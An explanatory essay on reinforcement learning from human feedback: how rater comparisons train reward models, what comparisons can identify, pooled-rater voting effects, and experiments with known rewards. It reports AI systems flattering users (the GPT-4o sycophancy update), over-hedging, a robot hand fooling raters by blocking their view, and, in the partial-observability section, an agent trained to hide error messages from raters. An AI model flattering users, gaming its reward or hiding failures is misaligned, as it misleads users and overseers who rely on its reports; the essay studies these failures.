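# Human raters as a proxy for reward: what their judgements show about whether a model has learned a preference

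## How raters come to represent a preference

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its outputs. Developers pay people, known as raters, to compare outputs. They train a second model, the reward model, to predict which output a rater would choose, and then adjust the original system until its outputs score well with the reward model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the method to simulated robots and Atari games, and developers of language models later adopted it and still use it. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the training text, and the system card OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 lists material from users and human trainers.

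Developers cannot write down the target preference, meaning the preference that the system should satisfy, so they use raters' choices in its place. This substitution depends on several separate assumptions, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

### Why developers ask people

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to earn a high reward, so it needs a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to every behaviour or output. An Atari game already has one in its score, but a task like cleaning a table doesn't. An engineer could write a simple function of the robot's sensor readings, but as Christiano and colleagues pointed out, the robot would often maximise that function without doing what anyone wanted. A person could demonstrate the task instead, unless the robot has many joints and a body very unlike a human's. Even then, people can usually recognise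 good behaviour when they see it.

For much of what people ask a chatbot, nobody has a formula that scores the answers. Suppose a man who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore back, and a developer shows a rater two answers. Answer A is warm and well organised, and tells him that a few days of ibuprofen with food should be fine. Answer B is shorter and rather blunt. It warns that the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding and tells him to ask his doctor or pharmacist about something else. A program can count words or look for a warning, but a long answer with a warning in it can still be bad, so the developer asks the rater which answer is better.

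Mathematics and programming often avoid the problem because a program can check the result. Preferences are used for the remaining tasks, where there is no right answer, as the machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert puts it in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. The ibuprofen question falls between the two. The bleeding risk is a matter of fact and the tone is a matter of taste, and the rater has to judge both with one click. Developers can also give a grader a rubric, a list of criteria to score against. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes rubrics and preferences as the two dominant kinds of training signal where no automatic check exists. A rubric makes the standard more explicit, though someone still has to choose the criteria.

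Relying on raters only works if judging a result is easier than producing it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) makes this one of its two main assumptions; the other is that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough from data. The paper acknowledges exceptions, such as yes-or-no questions, where judging an answer may be no easier than giving one, but argues that judging is easier if the user also wants an explanation. An explanation helps less in the ibuprofen example, because a rater who has never heard of the interaction may find a wrong explanation as convincing as a right one.

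### From a choice to a trained model

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, an early model trained in this way. About 40 contractors first wrote sample answers, and the team trained the language model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model answers to each prompt. Ranking saves effort because four ranked answers yield six pairs and nine yield 36. The team used these pairs to train the reward model, a language model modified to output a single number instead of text.

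The next step involved no raters. The model being trained, called the policy, answered prompts from a set of about 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty kept the policy close to its starting point, because if it strays too far it can learn to give answers that the reward model overrates. Contractors then compared the finished model with others on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. They preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time.

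Researchers train a reward model largely because reinforcement learning needs far more judgements than people can supply. The raters in Christiano and colleagues' experiments gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

To turn choices into numbers, developers use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If answers A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability that a rater picks A:

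P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

With rewards of 2 and 1, the difference is 1, and the probability is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or 73%. Equal rewards give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way. The gap between two players' ratings gives an estimate of how likely one is to beat the other.

Training fits rewards to the raters' choices. For each pair, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the model gave A 73%, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over all pairs.

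Rewards of 12 and 11 also give 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 12 is therefore high or low only relative to other rewards. Adding ten to every reward would change no prediction, and Christiano and colleagues shifted and rescaled theirs to average zero. The labels are also relative. Lambert notes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, that the chosen answer is only better than the alternatives shown, and that all of them may be wrong. If the rater had seen two answers that both recommended ibuprofen, the rater would still have chosen one. A figure of 73% could also come either from one rater who wavers or from a group of decided raters who disagree with each other.

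The formula also implies that raters almost never make a mistake when one option is far better. Christiano and colleagues thought this unrealistic, so they assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. This caps the predicted probability that the rater picks the better option at 95%, however much better it is.

### The two jobs raters do

Raters supply the training signal and also test the finished model. The same team of contractors did both jobs for InstructGPT. Anthropic also uses crowd workers for both preference selection and safety evaluation, according to unofficial notes on its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview.

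To check whether InstructGPT had merely picked up the quirks of its 40 original raters, Ouyang and colleagues hired a second group who had produced none of the training data. These raters preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original raters, which is fair evidence that it had not. But the new raters came from the same vendors, so the check is unlikely to catch a mistake that most such raters would make.

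Suppose seven in ten raters without medical training prefer answer A. The reward model learns to give similar answers higher scores, and the policy produces more of them. When the developer hires a new group of raters to test the policy, about seven in ten approve, which looks like a successful replication. Hiring ten times as many raters would only make the estimate of seven in ten more precise.

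Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that independent errors around a stable preference average out as labels accumulate, while errors that push in one direction remain. They hypothesise that stressful working conditions shift what raters reward, but leave this for others to test. More evidence supports other sources of shared error. For example, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) note in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that raters asked to pick text that satisfies certain constraints can come to favour evasive answers.

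InstructGPT's tendency to hedge too much probably began this way. When it was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, its answer was that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected their own instructions, which told raters to reward humility about what one knows. They noticed the habit while using the model, and a preference rate from raters who also favoured hedging might well have concealed it. However, they told raters to put helpfulness first in training, and truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation, so the evaluation did not simply repeat the training signal.

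In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signal. Before release, the company also tried the model on a small number of users, whose ratings and choices suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI relied on the users' response and released the update, then began withdrawing it within days. The update combined several changes, so the thumbs data may not have been the only cause. Still, OpenAI had used users' approval both to train the model and to test it, and the warning came from people applying a different standard.

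### Whose preference is the target

Whether answer A is a mistake depends on whose preference counts. The user, the man with the sore back, may be hoping for permission to take the tablets he already has. A pharmacist, as the expert, would want him warned. The developer may have a written policy, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. The public also has a stake because the same system answers everyone, and people disagree about how cautious it should be.

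In practice, raters' judgements mix the preferences of several groups. Ouyang and colleagues report that their raters made the choices, but the researchers wrote the instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room, and OpenAI's customers determined the prompts. The raters had to guess from the prompt alone what its writer wanted. "The user" could also mean either the customer building a product or the person using it, and the customer might want people to spend more time on the product than they would choose for themselves. Casper and colleagues add that OpenAI had picked its raters partly for agreement with the researchers, which tilts the sample towards the developer's view before rating begins.

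Ouyang and colleagues claimed only to have fitted a model to a particular group of people for a particular use, and explicitly did not claim that this was the right group. Leike and colleagues had earlier set that question aside, calling it the "preference payload". Setting it aside is reasonable in an engineering paper, but it affects how to interpret the results. The 85% figure is direct evidence of what OpenAI's contractors liked, but using it as evidence of what a pharmacist would like requires a further argument.

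### From approval to a learned preference

To go from "raters approve of this model" to "this model has learned the target preference" takes several inferences. Casper and colleagues sort the known problems of RLHF by stage, into those of the feedback, the reward model and the policy. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, stress that the tests developers run on the finished model can also come apart from the reward model and the policy. Put in order, the inferences are these:

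1. The rater's choice expresses a preference that the rater actually has. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) questions this for routine items such as stock greetings, on which a rater may have no view at all. In the ratings data analysed there, identical content received scores across the entire scale.

2. The rater's preference matches the target. This fails for the rater who picks answer A. It also failed for a robot hand that Casper and colleagues describe, which researchers were training to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight to the object, where it looked the same to them as a hand reaching for it. Taking more care would not have helped them, because the pictures lacked depth.

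3. The reward model matches the raters' judgements, including on outputs that no rater has compared. Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023), in *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, put the usual agreement at roughly 60 to 75%. InstructGPT's reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of raters they had trained on and 69.6% of the choices of other raters. That is better than it sounds, since the raters agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. It is an average over ordinary answers, though, and gives little assurance about strange ones.

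4. A higher score from the reward model means a better output by the target. Leike and colleagues already kept the alignment of the reward model apart from the alignment of the policy. Training favours whatever scores well, so where the reward model is wrong, the policy may learn to exploit the error. Lambert and Calandra object to the habit of treating a rising reward as proof that the model is improving, and Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy".

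5. The policy earns approval because it pursues the target, and will go on pursuing it in new situations. Imagine one policy that gives accurate medical advice and another that gives whatever advice an untrained reader finds convincing. On most questions the two may answer alike, and raters will approve of both. To tell them apart, a developer needs questions on which accurate and convincing advice differ, and a judge who can see the difference.

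Companies rarely release the preference data for their commercial models. As Lambert observes, this means outsiders cannot tell whether a trained model reflects even the instructions its raters received.

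## What comparisons can reveal in principle

Collecting more ratings reduces random error in a reward model, but some uncertainty would remain even with an unlimited supply, and its extent can be calculated mathematically. The usual method is to assume that raters compare every pair of behaviours any number of times and choose exactly as a given formula predicts, and then to work out which reward functions would produce those choices. If several would, the reward function is only partially identifiable, and the data cannot be used to tell which is right. This is harmless if the same behaviour is optimal under all of them, but may matter if it is not.

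### Reward functions that fit the same comparisons

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out which reward functions it is impossible to distinguish using comparisons. The paper treats a task as a series of steps, each with its own reward, and assumes that raters compare two series by their total rewards. It also assumes that raters' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, so the gap between the totals can be calculated from how often raters prefer one series to the other.

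If raters could compare any two stretches of behaviour, of any length, their choices would determine the reward of every step that can occur. But if they compare only complete runs from the start of the task, two kinds of change to the reward function would not alter any of their choices.

One kind of change to a reward function moves reward between steps. For example, one reward function gives a robot 10 for delivering a parcel. A second gives it 4 for picking the parcel up and 6 for delivering it, and subtracts the 4 if the robot puts the parcel down or stops while holding it. Every complete run has the same total under both, so the best policy is the same. In general, this kind of change assigns each situation s a number Φ(s), equal at all starting points, and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step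 of delay. In the parcel example, γ is 1, and Φ is 4 while the robot holds the parcel and 0 otherwise. Skalse and colleagues note that changes of this type preserve the best policy in every environment.

The other kind changes the rewards of steps that the system cannot reach. If the robot's warehouse has a locked room, no run ever enters it, and the reward for what happens inside could be anything. This does no harm until someone opens the door, when the robot will act on whatever rewards the learning method filled in. No number of comparisons from the old environment can guarantee that the learned rewards are right in the new one.

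Raters who make mistakes can reveal more than raters who don't. A rater who always picks the series with the higher total shows which one is better but not by how much, and the size of the difference matters when outcomes depend on luck. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a system can play safe and get 0, or gamble with an even chance of winning a prize or losing 10. The gamble is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11, and −0.5 if it is 9. With either prize, an error-free rater prefers winning to playing safe and playing safe to losing, so even unlimited comparisons of these outcomes can't show whether the system should gamble.

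Comparisons from a Bradley-Terry rater would distinguish the two prizes, because the rater makes mistakes at a different rate for each. With the prize of 11, the rater would wrongly prefer playing safe to winning about once in 60,000 comparisons, and with the prize of 9 about once in 8,000. No developer collects enough ratings of one pair to see that difference, and Skalse and colleagues stress that the result relies heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes. It would be easier to ask raters about the gamble itself, because preferences between gambles determine the relative sizes of the totals even if the raters make no mistakes.

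These results also assume that the environment is finite and fully visible, and that the data are generated as the learning method assumes. Combining two sources of data reduces any remaining ambiguity if each resolves something the other leaves open. Most sources have similar gaps within a single environment, so Skalse and colleagues suggest collecting data in several. In the warehouse, that would mean showing raters some runs with the door open.

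### Judging totals and judging decisions

Any method that infers what people want from what they choose needs a model of how they choose. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no such model will ever be entirely accurate. They study learning from demonstrations, but the same difficulty arises with comparisons.

The usual model of comparisons assumes that raters add up the rewards within each clip. Knox and colleagues doubt that people do this. In one of their examples, the first clip shows a car speeding towards a brick wall and ends before the car hits it. The second shows a car escaping a crash with only a scrape. The first clip has the higher total because only the scrape is penalised. Knox and colleagues suspect that most people would prefer the second.

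They proposed that people judge by regret, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. Where luck plays no part, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (rewards in the clip + V(end))

where V is the total reward that the best policy could still collect from that point. Suppose a vehicle pays 1 for every step until it reaches its destination, and starts five steps away, so V(start) is −5. In one clip it takes two steps towards the destination, which leaves it three steps away. Its regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0. In another it takes two steps in the wrong direction and ends seven steps away, with a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. Both clips have a total of −2, so a rater who judges by totals would be indifferent between them. Where luck does matter, regret depends on what an action brings on average. Buying a lottery ticket is then a poor decision even in the clip where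 the ticket wins.

Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons of clips by regret always identify a reward function with the correct optimal policies. The lowest possible regret is zero, and a clip has zero regret exactly when every action in it is optimal. These clips rank highest, so the ranking shows which actions are optimal in each situation. This works whether or not raters make random mistakes, but it requires them to recognise optimal behaviour, which is a strong assumption for raters without expertise in the task.

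Comparisons by totals have no such guarantee. As with single answers, adding a constant to every reward leaves choices between clips of equal length unchanged, but here it can change the best policy. In the vehicle's case, adding 2 changes the reward for each step from −1 to 1, and the best policy is then to drive for ever and never arrive. Skalse and colleagues avoid this by letting raters compare clips of different lengths. The problem disappears if every run lasts equally long, which may be one reason researchers so often fix the length of runs. Knox and colleagues also found that comparisons of single-step clips do not show how much weight to give to later rewards.

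Suppose that raters judge by regret while the developer assumes that they judge by totals. Each step in the right direction has a regret of 0 and each step in the wrong direction a regret of 2, so the learned rewards are 0 and −2, plus a constant that the data don't determine. If the constant is 1.5, the rewards are 1.5 and −0.5. A vehicle that shuttles back and forth then gains 1 on every round trip, so it again has no incentive to arrive. The error comes only from how the developer decoded the raters' choices, which consistently favoured progress towards the destination.

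Knox and colleagues tested which model fits people better by teaching participants a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and road surfaces, coins and roadblocks made small differences. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants. The average penalty (the same logarithmic penalty that developers use to train reward models) was 0.57 for regret and 0.62 for totals, against 0.69 for guessing. The regret model typically gave a probability of about 57% to the choice a person made, and the totals model about 54%. Regret therefore fits better, though neither model predicts individual choices well. With enough data, both models led to near-optimal driving, but regret did so more often with small samples. The team had collected a second batch of clips to help the totals model,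 which did worse than random driving without it.

Judgements based on regret can fail to distinguish between reward functions that would value actions differently in a new environment. Suppose an action leads equally often to two outcomes, each worth 2. A reward function that makes them worth 4 and 0 has the same average, so it produces the same regret and the same choices. If the first outcome occurs 90% of the time in a new environment, the original function still values the action at 2, but the other values it at 3.6. Skalse and colleagues proved that such data place no constraint on an action's average reward wherever the outcome probabilities have changed. Their theorem covers anything that can be calculated from the long-run value of actions, including regret, and assumes that rewards may depend on the outcome as well as the action. Raters who judged outcomes as well as decisions would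 remove much of this ambiguity.

### Getting people to fit the model

A developer could try to get people to follow a formula instead of looking for one that describes them. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested this in the same kind of delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (revised April 2026). They taught all participants the rewards, so they knew what the participants wanted, and randomly assigned them to an intervention or a control group. They then measured how well each preference model predicted the participants' choices and how well a policy trained on those choices performed.

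The team tried three interventions. The first displayed each clip's total or regret, without telling people to use it. This requires the developer to already know the reward function, so it serves as a proof of concept. The second trained people to calculate one of the two numbers, with practice and feedback. The third changed only the question. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?", and the others saw either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

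| Intervention | Intended basis for choices | People (intervention / control) | Shift in choices | Learned reward function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number on screen | Total | 39 / 42 | Clear | Better |
| Number on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Clear | Better |
| Training | Total | 10 / 10 | Clear | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Clear | Better |
| Training, then a different game | Total | 10 / 10 | Clear | Better |
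| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | None | Better |
| New question | Total | 9 / 9 | Small | Better |
| New question | Regret | 9 / 9 | Slight, not significant | Better |
| New question, game with luck | Change in prospects | 10 / 10 | Slight, not significant | Better |
| New question, game with luck | Regret | 10 / 10 | Not significant | Mixed |

"Change in prospects" means the rewards in a clip plus any improvement in what the vehicle could still earn, including the effects of luck. The question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to encourage people to judge by this measure, but it significantly moved them towards judging by regret.

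Training people to judge by total reward made their choices fit the total-reward model much better, but the learned reward function got worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of total reward, which remains even when people follow the model perfectly. Training in regret did not carry over to a second, spaceship-themed game, probably because calculating regret while learning new rules tired people. There was also less room for improvement, because untrained people's choices already fitted regret better than trained people's choices fitted total reward.

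The groups are small, apart from those who saw the numbers, and the learned reward functions were judged by comparing graphs by eye. I would be wary of any single row, but the shifts in choice are more convincing taken together. They mean that two people who want the same things can give different answers because they were asked different questions. This has limited practical importance for chatbots so far because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most chatbot training treats a whole answer as one step, and the models of choice then largely coincide. They expect the differences to matter more when language models train on longer tasks.

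### Pooling raters who want different things

Everything so far concerns a single set of wants, but developers pool choices from many people, and the reward model's input usually doesn't identify who made each choice. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from that input. Examples include the rater's identity and the instructions the rater was following.

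Suppose 60% of raters value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.9, the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 1, and nobody makes mistakes. A wins 60% of comparisons, so the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 0.41 higher than B's. But the mean value of A is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the mean value of B is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94. The comparisons don't show that the majority only slightly prefers A while the minority strongly prefers B.

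More comparisons would not help, because a second population with a different best answer could produce identical data. If 60% valued A at 1 and B at 0, and 40% valued A at 0.9 and B at 1, A would again win 60% of the time. But its mean value would be 0.96 against 0.4 for B, making A the best answer, whereas in the first population it was B. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved more generally that for any method that learns from comparisons alone, there is some population whose mean values it will rank wrongly, even with unlimited data.

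They also proved that standard training instead ranks answers by their average rate of winning against all the alternatives, a voting rule known as the Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to fit any ranking, and pairs drawn evenly from all the alternatives.

The ranking therefore depends on which other answers the developer includes. If the developer adds an answer C, the majority in the first population might rank the three A, B, C and the minority B, C, A. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, so its average is 70%. B now comes first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

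Raters can exploit this. If the majority falsely reports that it prefers C to B, B's average falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins again with 60%. The Borda count is well known to have this weakness, and Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that raters may have an incentive to misreport their preferences. Paid raters with no stake in the product may not bother to do this, but users who click thumbs up or down might.

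Their example of the harm is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on their choices teaches the chatbot to leave it out. This is slightly more convenient for most students, but a few may never learn how they could afford college.

If the differences between raters behave like independent random noise with the same distribution for every answer, pooling their comparisons ranks answers by wins in the same order as by mean value. The two rankings can differ when strong feelings cluster around particular answers, as they do with the grant. Whether the mean is the right target is also debatable, because it gives more weight to people with extreme preferences, and Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to them could be dangerous.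 Whatever the right target is, a developer who trains on pooled comparisons is using a voting rule, perhaps unintentionally.

To recover the mean, a developer would need to know how strongly people feel. Numerical scores would provide this in theory, if one person's 0.9 means the same as another's. Recording who the raters are, or which instructions they followed, would at least let the developer train separate reward models and decide openly how to combine them.

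When nobody has recorded the context, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the reward model predicts a range of values for each answer instead of one number. A wide range suggests that something hidden divides the raters. They tested this on a public dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on both sets of choices scored the harmful answer above the safe one 25% of the time. A model that predicted ranges, and judged each answer by the bottom of its range, did so 13% of the time. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, against 68% for the ordinary model. Predicting ranges without judging answers by the bottom of the range gave no improvement. The method is useful for finding disagreement, but it still learns from comparisons,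 so the proof still applies to it.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

The raters of the robot hand in the previous section saw pictures without depth. A rater of a software agent may see a summary or a log but not most of the work. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what training rewards when raters see only part of what happened. In its model, raters use what they observe to form a belief about what probably happened, then compare behaviours by the total reward they expect given that belief. A developer who ignores the raters' limited view ends up training the policy to look as good as possible to them.

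Lang and colleagues define two ways for this to go wrong, both relative to a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- Deceptive inflation: the policy leads raters to overestimate it more, on average, than they overestimate the reference policy, and it looks better to them.
- Overjustification: the policy leads raters to underestimate it less than they underestimate the reference policy, but it achieves less. It pays too much to make a good impression.

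Neither definition mentions intention, so a policy can meet the first without any plan to deceive. The main theorem shows that when the policy that looks best is not truly best, and the truly best policy does not look best, the policy that looks best must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The proof assumes that each situation always produces the same observation, that data are unlimited, and that raters choose according to the Bradley-Terry formula, given what they believe. Real raters follow the formula less closely, and Lang and colleagues regard this last assumption as optimistic.

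In their simplest example, an agent installs two pieces of software and the rater sees only a log. The first installation works and is worth 1. The second succeeds half the time, bringing the total to 11 if it works and −4 if it fails. The agent can run the second installation with a command that hides error messages, but then a failure brings the total to −5, because the user dislikes not being told.

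With normal logging, the agent earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5 on average. If it hides errors, it earns 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−5) = 3.0, so it should log normally. But after a hidden failure, the log shows only that the first installation worked. The rater can't tell whether the agent stopped there, for a total of 1, or failed and hid the error, for a total of −5. A rater who thinks these equally likely values the log at −2. The rater therefore values hiding errors at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4.5 and normal logging at 3.5. Training selects the policy that hides errors, which the rater overestimates by 1.5 on average.

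This rater was already fairly suspicious. With these numbers, normal logging looks better only if the rater is more than five-sixths (about 83%) sure that a missing message means a hidden failure.

A rater's suspicion can also lead training to select the wrong behaviour. Suppose the second installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the first and collect 1. The log then shows nothing about a second installation, and a rater who is 90% sure that this silence means a hidden failure values it at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Attempting the second installation openly is worth 0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.5, and the rater values it correctly because the log shows the result. Training therefore selects overjustification, in which the agent makes a pointless attempt only because the log will show that it hid nothing.

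The developer could try to avoid this problem by modelling what raters believe when they see each log and correcting for it. Lang and colleagues worked out how much ambiguity this would leave. Sometimes there is none, and small errors in the assumed beliefs then cause only small errors in the learned totals. In the installation example, some ambiguity remains. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent hid errors, so the developer can learn only the average value of the two cases from the rater's choices. Suppose the rater thinks the two cases equally likely, and the true value of each is 11. The choices would fit equally well with values of 21 for a success with errors hidden and 1 for a success with normal logging. A developer who learned the second pair of values would train the agent to hide errors, despite having a perfect model of the rater.

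Lang and colleagues ran four small tests with simulated raters, and ordinary training never found the best policy. Training that accounted for the raters' beliefs found it in three tests, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors. This training was given the raters' exact beliefs, but real beliefs differ from person to person, and nobody forms a belief about every detail of a complex system.

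Letting raters see the missing part would help more. In the installation example, showing them the command would be enough. Where full inspection every time is impractical, Lang and colleagues suggest mixing a few complete inspections with many partial ones. They also suggest letting raters question the policy about what happened, but that requires a way to find out what the policy represents about the situation and translate it into terms a person understands.

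## Experiments in which the target preference is known

The proofs in the previous section assume an unlimited number of comparisons. To learn what happens with a few hundred or a few thousand, researchers often choose the target preference themselves. They write a reward function, or use an existing model as one, and a program uses it to rate the system's behaviour. The system learns only from these ratings, and the researchers then score it with the same reward function.

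When the target preference is known, researchers can tell whether a policy really improved or only earned higher scores from its reward model, and they can repeat the experiment cheaply. The developers of a chatbot can't measure success this way, because they can only score it with more judgements. But experiments with a known target assume that people's preferences behave like those of the program that stands in for them.

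### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues established this experimental design in 2017 with eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, all of which already had a reward function or a score. They hid the rewards and scores from the learning system and instead gave it comparisons between clips a second or two long. Contractors made the comparisons in some runs, and in others they came from a simulated rater, a program that always picked the clip with the higher total reward.

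With 700 comparisons from the simulated rater, the robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the reward function itself. With 1,400 they did slightly better, perhaps because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way. Comparisons from people were usually a little less effective than simulated ones, ranging from half as effective to equally effective depending on the robot task. On most of the Atari games, people's comparisons often did about as well as 40% fewer simulated ones.

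In two cases the system earned more reward when trained on people's judgements than on the program's, because the people departed from the reward function. The instructions for a four-legged robot told contractors to prefer clips in which it stood upright, and this helped it learn to move. In the racing game Enduro, contractors gave credit for catching up with other cars, whereas the score rises only when the player overtakes one.

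In the best-known result, Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function. After about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright. This shows why the method is useful, but there was no score to check the result against. The evidence that it worked is that people who watched the robot saw backflips. That is good evidence because anyone can recognise a backflip, but human judgement would be much weaker evidence for the quality of advice about blood thinners.

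A simulated rater that never makes a mistake is unrealistic, so Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark in which each simulated rater has a particular flaw. Their general formula for the probability that a rater prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is

P(clip 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

where G is a weighted total of the rewards in a clip. The number β sets how consistent the rater is. At zero the rater tosses a coin, and at very high values the rater always picks the clip with the higher G. A second number, γ, makes the rater short-sighted by multiplying each reward by γ once for every step that remains in the clip. The short-sighted rater in the benchmark has a γ of 0.9, so a step that comes twenty steps before the end counts for 0.9²⁰, or 12%, of what the last step counts for. This rater might prefer a robot that stumbles about and finishes well to one that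 walks steadily and trips at the end. Other simulated raters give the wrong answer 10% of the time, call a tie when the totals are close, or skip a pair when neither clip is any good.

Lee and colleagues tested two learning methods on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both methods did well when the rater declared ties or skipped pairs, and on the harder walking task they did better with such raters than with a perfect one. Wrong answers often led to poor results, even when they came from the rater with a β of 1, whose mistakes follow the Bradley-Terry formula that the learning methods assume. Such mistakes are informative when comparisons are unlimited, as the previous section showed, but with a limited number they seem mostly to mislead the system.

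These flaws are plausible guesses about how people judge. Lee and colleagues tested them one at a time and noted that perhaps none of them alone matches how people behave. All the simulated raters also share one reward function, so they differ only in how they apply it, such as by making mistakes or judging only part of the clip.

### What changes when people do the rating

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) ran the most direct check in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* They trained a simulated two-legged robot to stand, walk and run, using human labels for some policies and labels from an error-free simulated rater for others. For the human labels, they showed each pair of clips to 50 people and used the most common answer. A total of 2,033 people in 46 countries took part. Both kinds of policy received 1,000 labelled pairs over ten rounds,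 then trained for a long stretch with no new labels. The table gives their average scores as a share of the score achieved by a policy trained on the true reward function.

| Task | Up to the last round, people's labels | Up to the last round, simulated labels | After the last round, people's labels | After the last round, simulated labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand | 59% | 60% | 61% | 96% |
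| Walk | 56% | 54% | 80% | 91% |
| Run | 40% | 42% | 53% | 60% |

Policies trained on people's labels performed about the same as those trained on a program's labels until the last round, after which they fell behind on every task. Metcalf and colleagues think that people struggle to guide a policy once its behaviour is close to the target. A program adds up numbers, so it can still distinguish two nearly perfect stances that look the same to a person.

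Agreement between the raters rose as their labels became less useful. It went from about 0.1 in the first round to 0.45 in the last, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The team also tried training only on the 100 first-round pairs that raters agreed on most. For walking, this gave a score of 56%, compared with 87% for 100 pairs picked at random. It also gave a lower score for standing but made little difference for running.

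Agreement with the program's answers wasn't a good guide to how good the resulting policy would be either. In the first round, when everyone rated the same clips, the majority answer matched the program's on 71% of pairs for standing, 75% for walking and only 58% for running. Yet people's labels led to better policies than the program's on all three tasks, with the smallest difference on running. People could call a tie, and often did, whereas the program always picked a winner, even when both robots were flailing on the floor. Metcalf and colleagues suggest that this is why people's labels worked better at that stage, which would fit the benefit of ties in B-Pref.

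All these scores come from the reward function that also produced the simulated labels. When the policies trained on people's labels score lower, people may have judged badly, or they may have had a slightly different idea from the formula's of what it means to stand well. Metcalf and colleagues favour the first explanation, but the scores would look the same either way. A formula can describe a task poorly. The team noticed from the frames of one video that a robot trained to walk using people's labels was running, with both feet off the ground.

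Experiments like this may also overstate how closely people's judgements match the program's, because the instructions often describe the reward function in words. In *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muslimani and Taylor, 2024), 16 people rated a robot that had to swing a pole upright and balance it. The instructions told them to prefer the clip in which the pole swung higher, even if neither was good. The paper's new method, which first trains the reward model to give random movements a low reward, beat an older method with human raters, as it had with simulated ones. This is encouraging, but 12 of the participants had a background in AI, and the participants were following a simple rule much like the program's, which raters could not be given for a task like judging medical advice.

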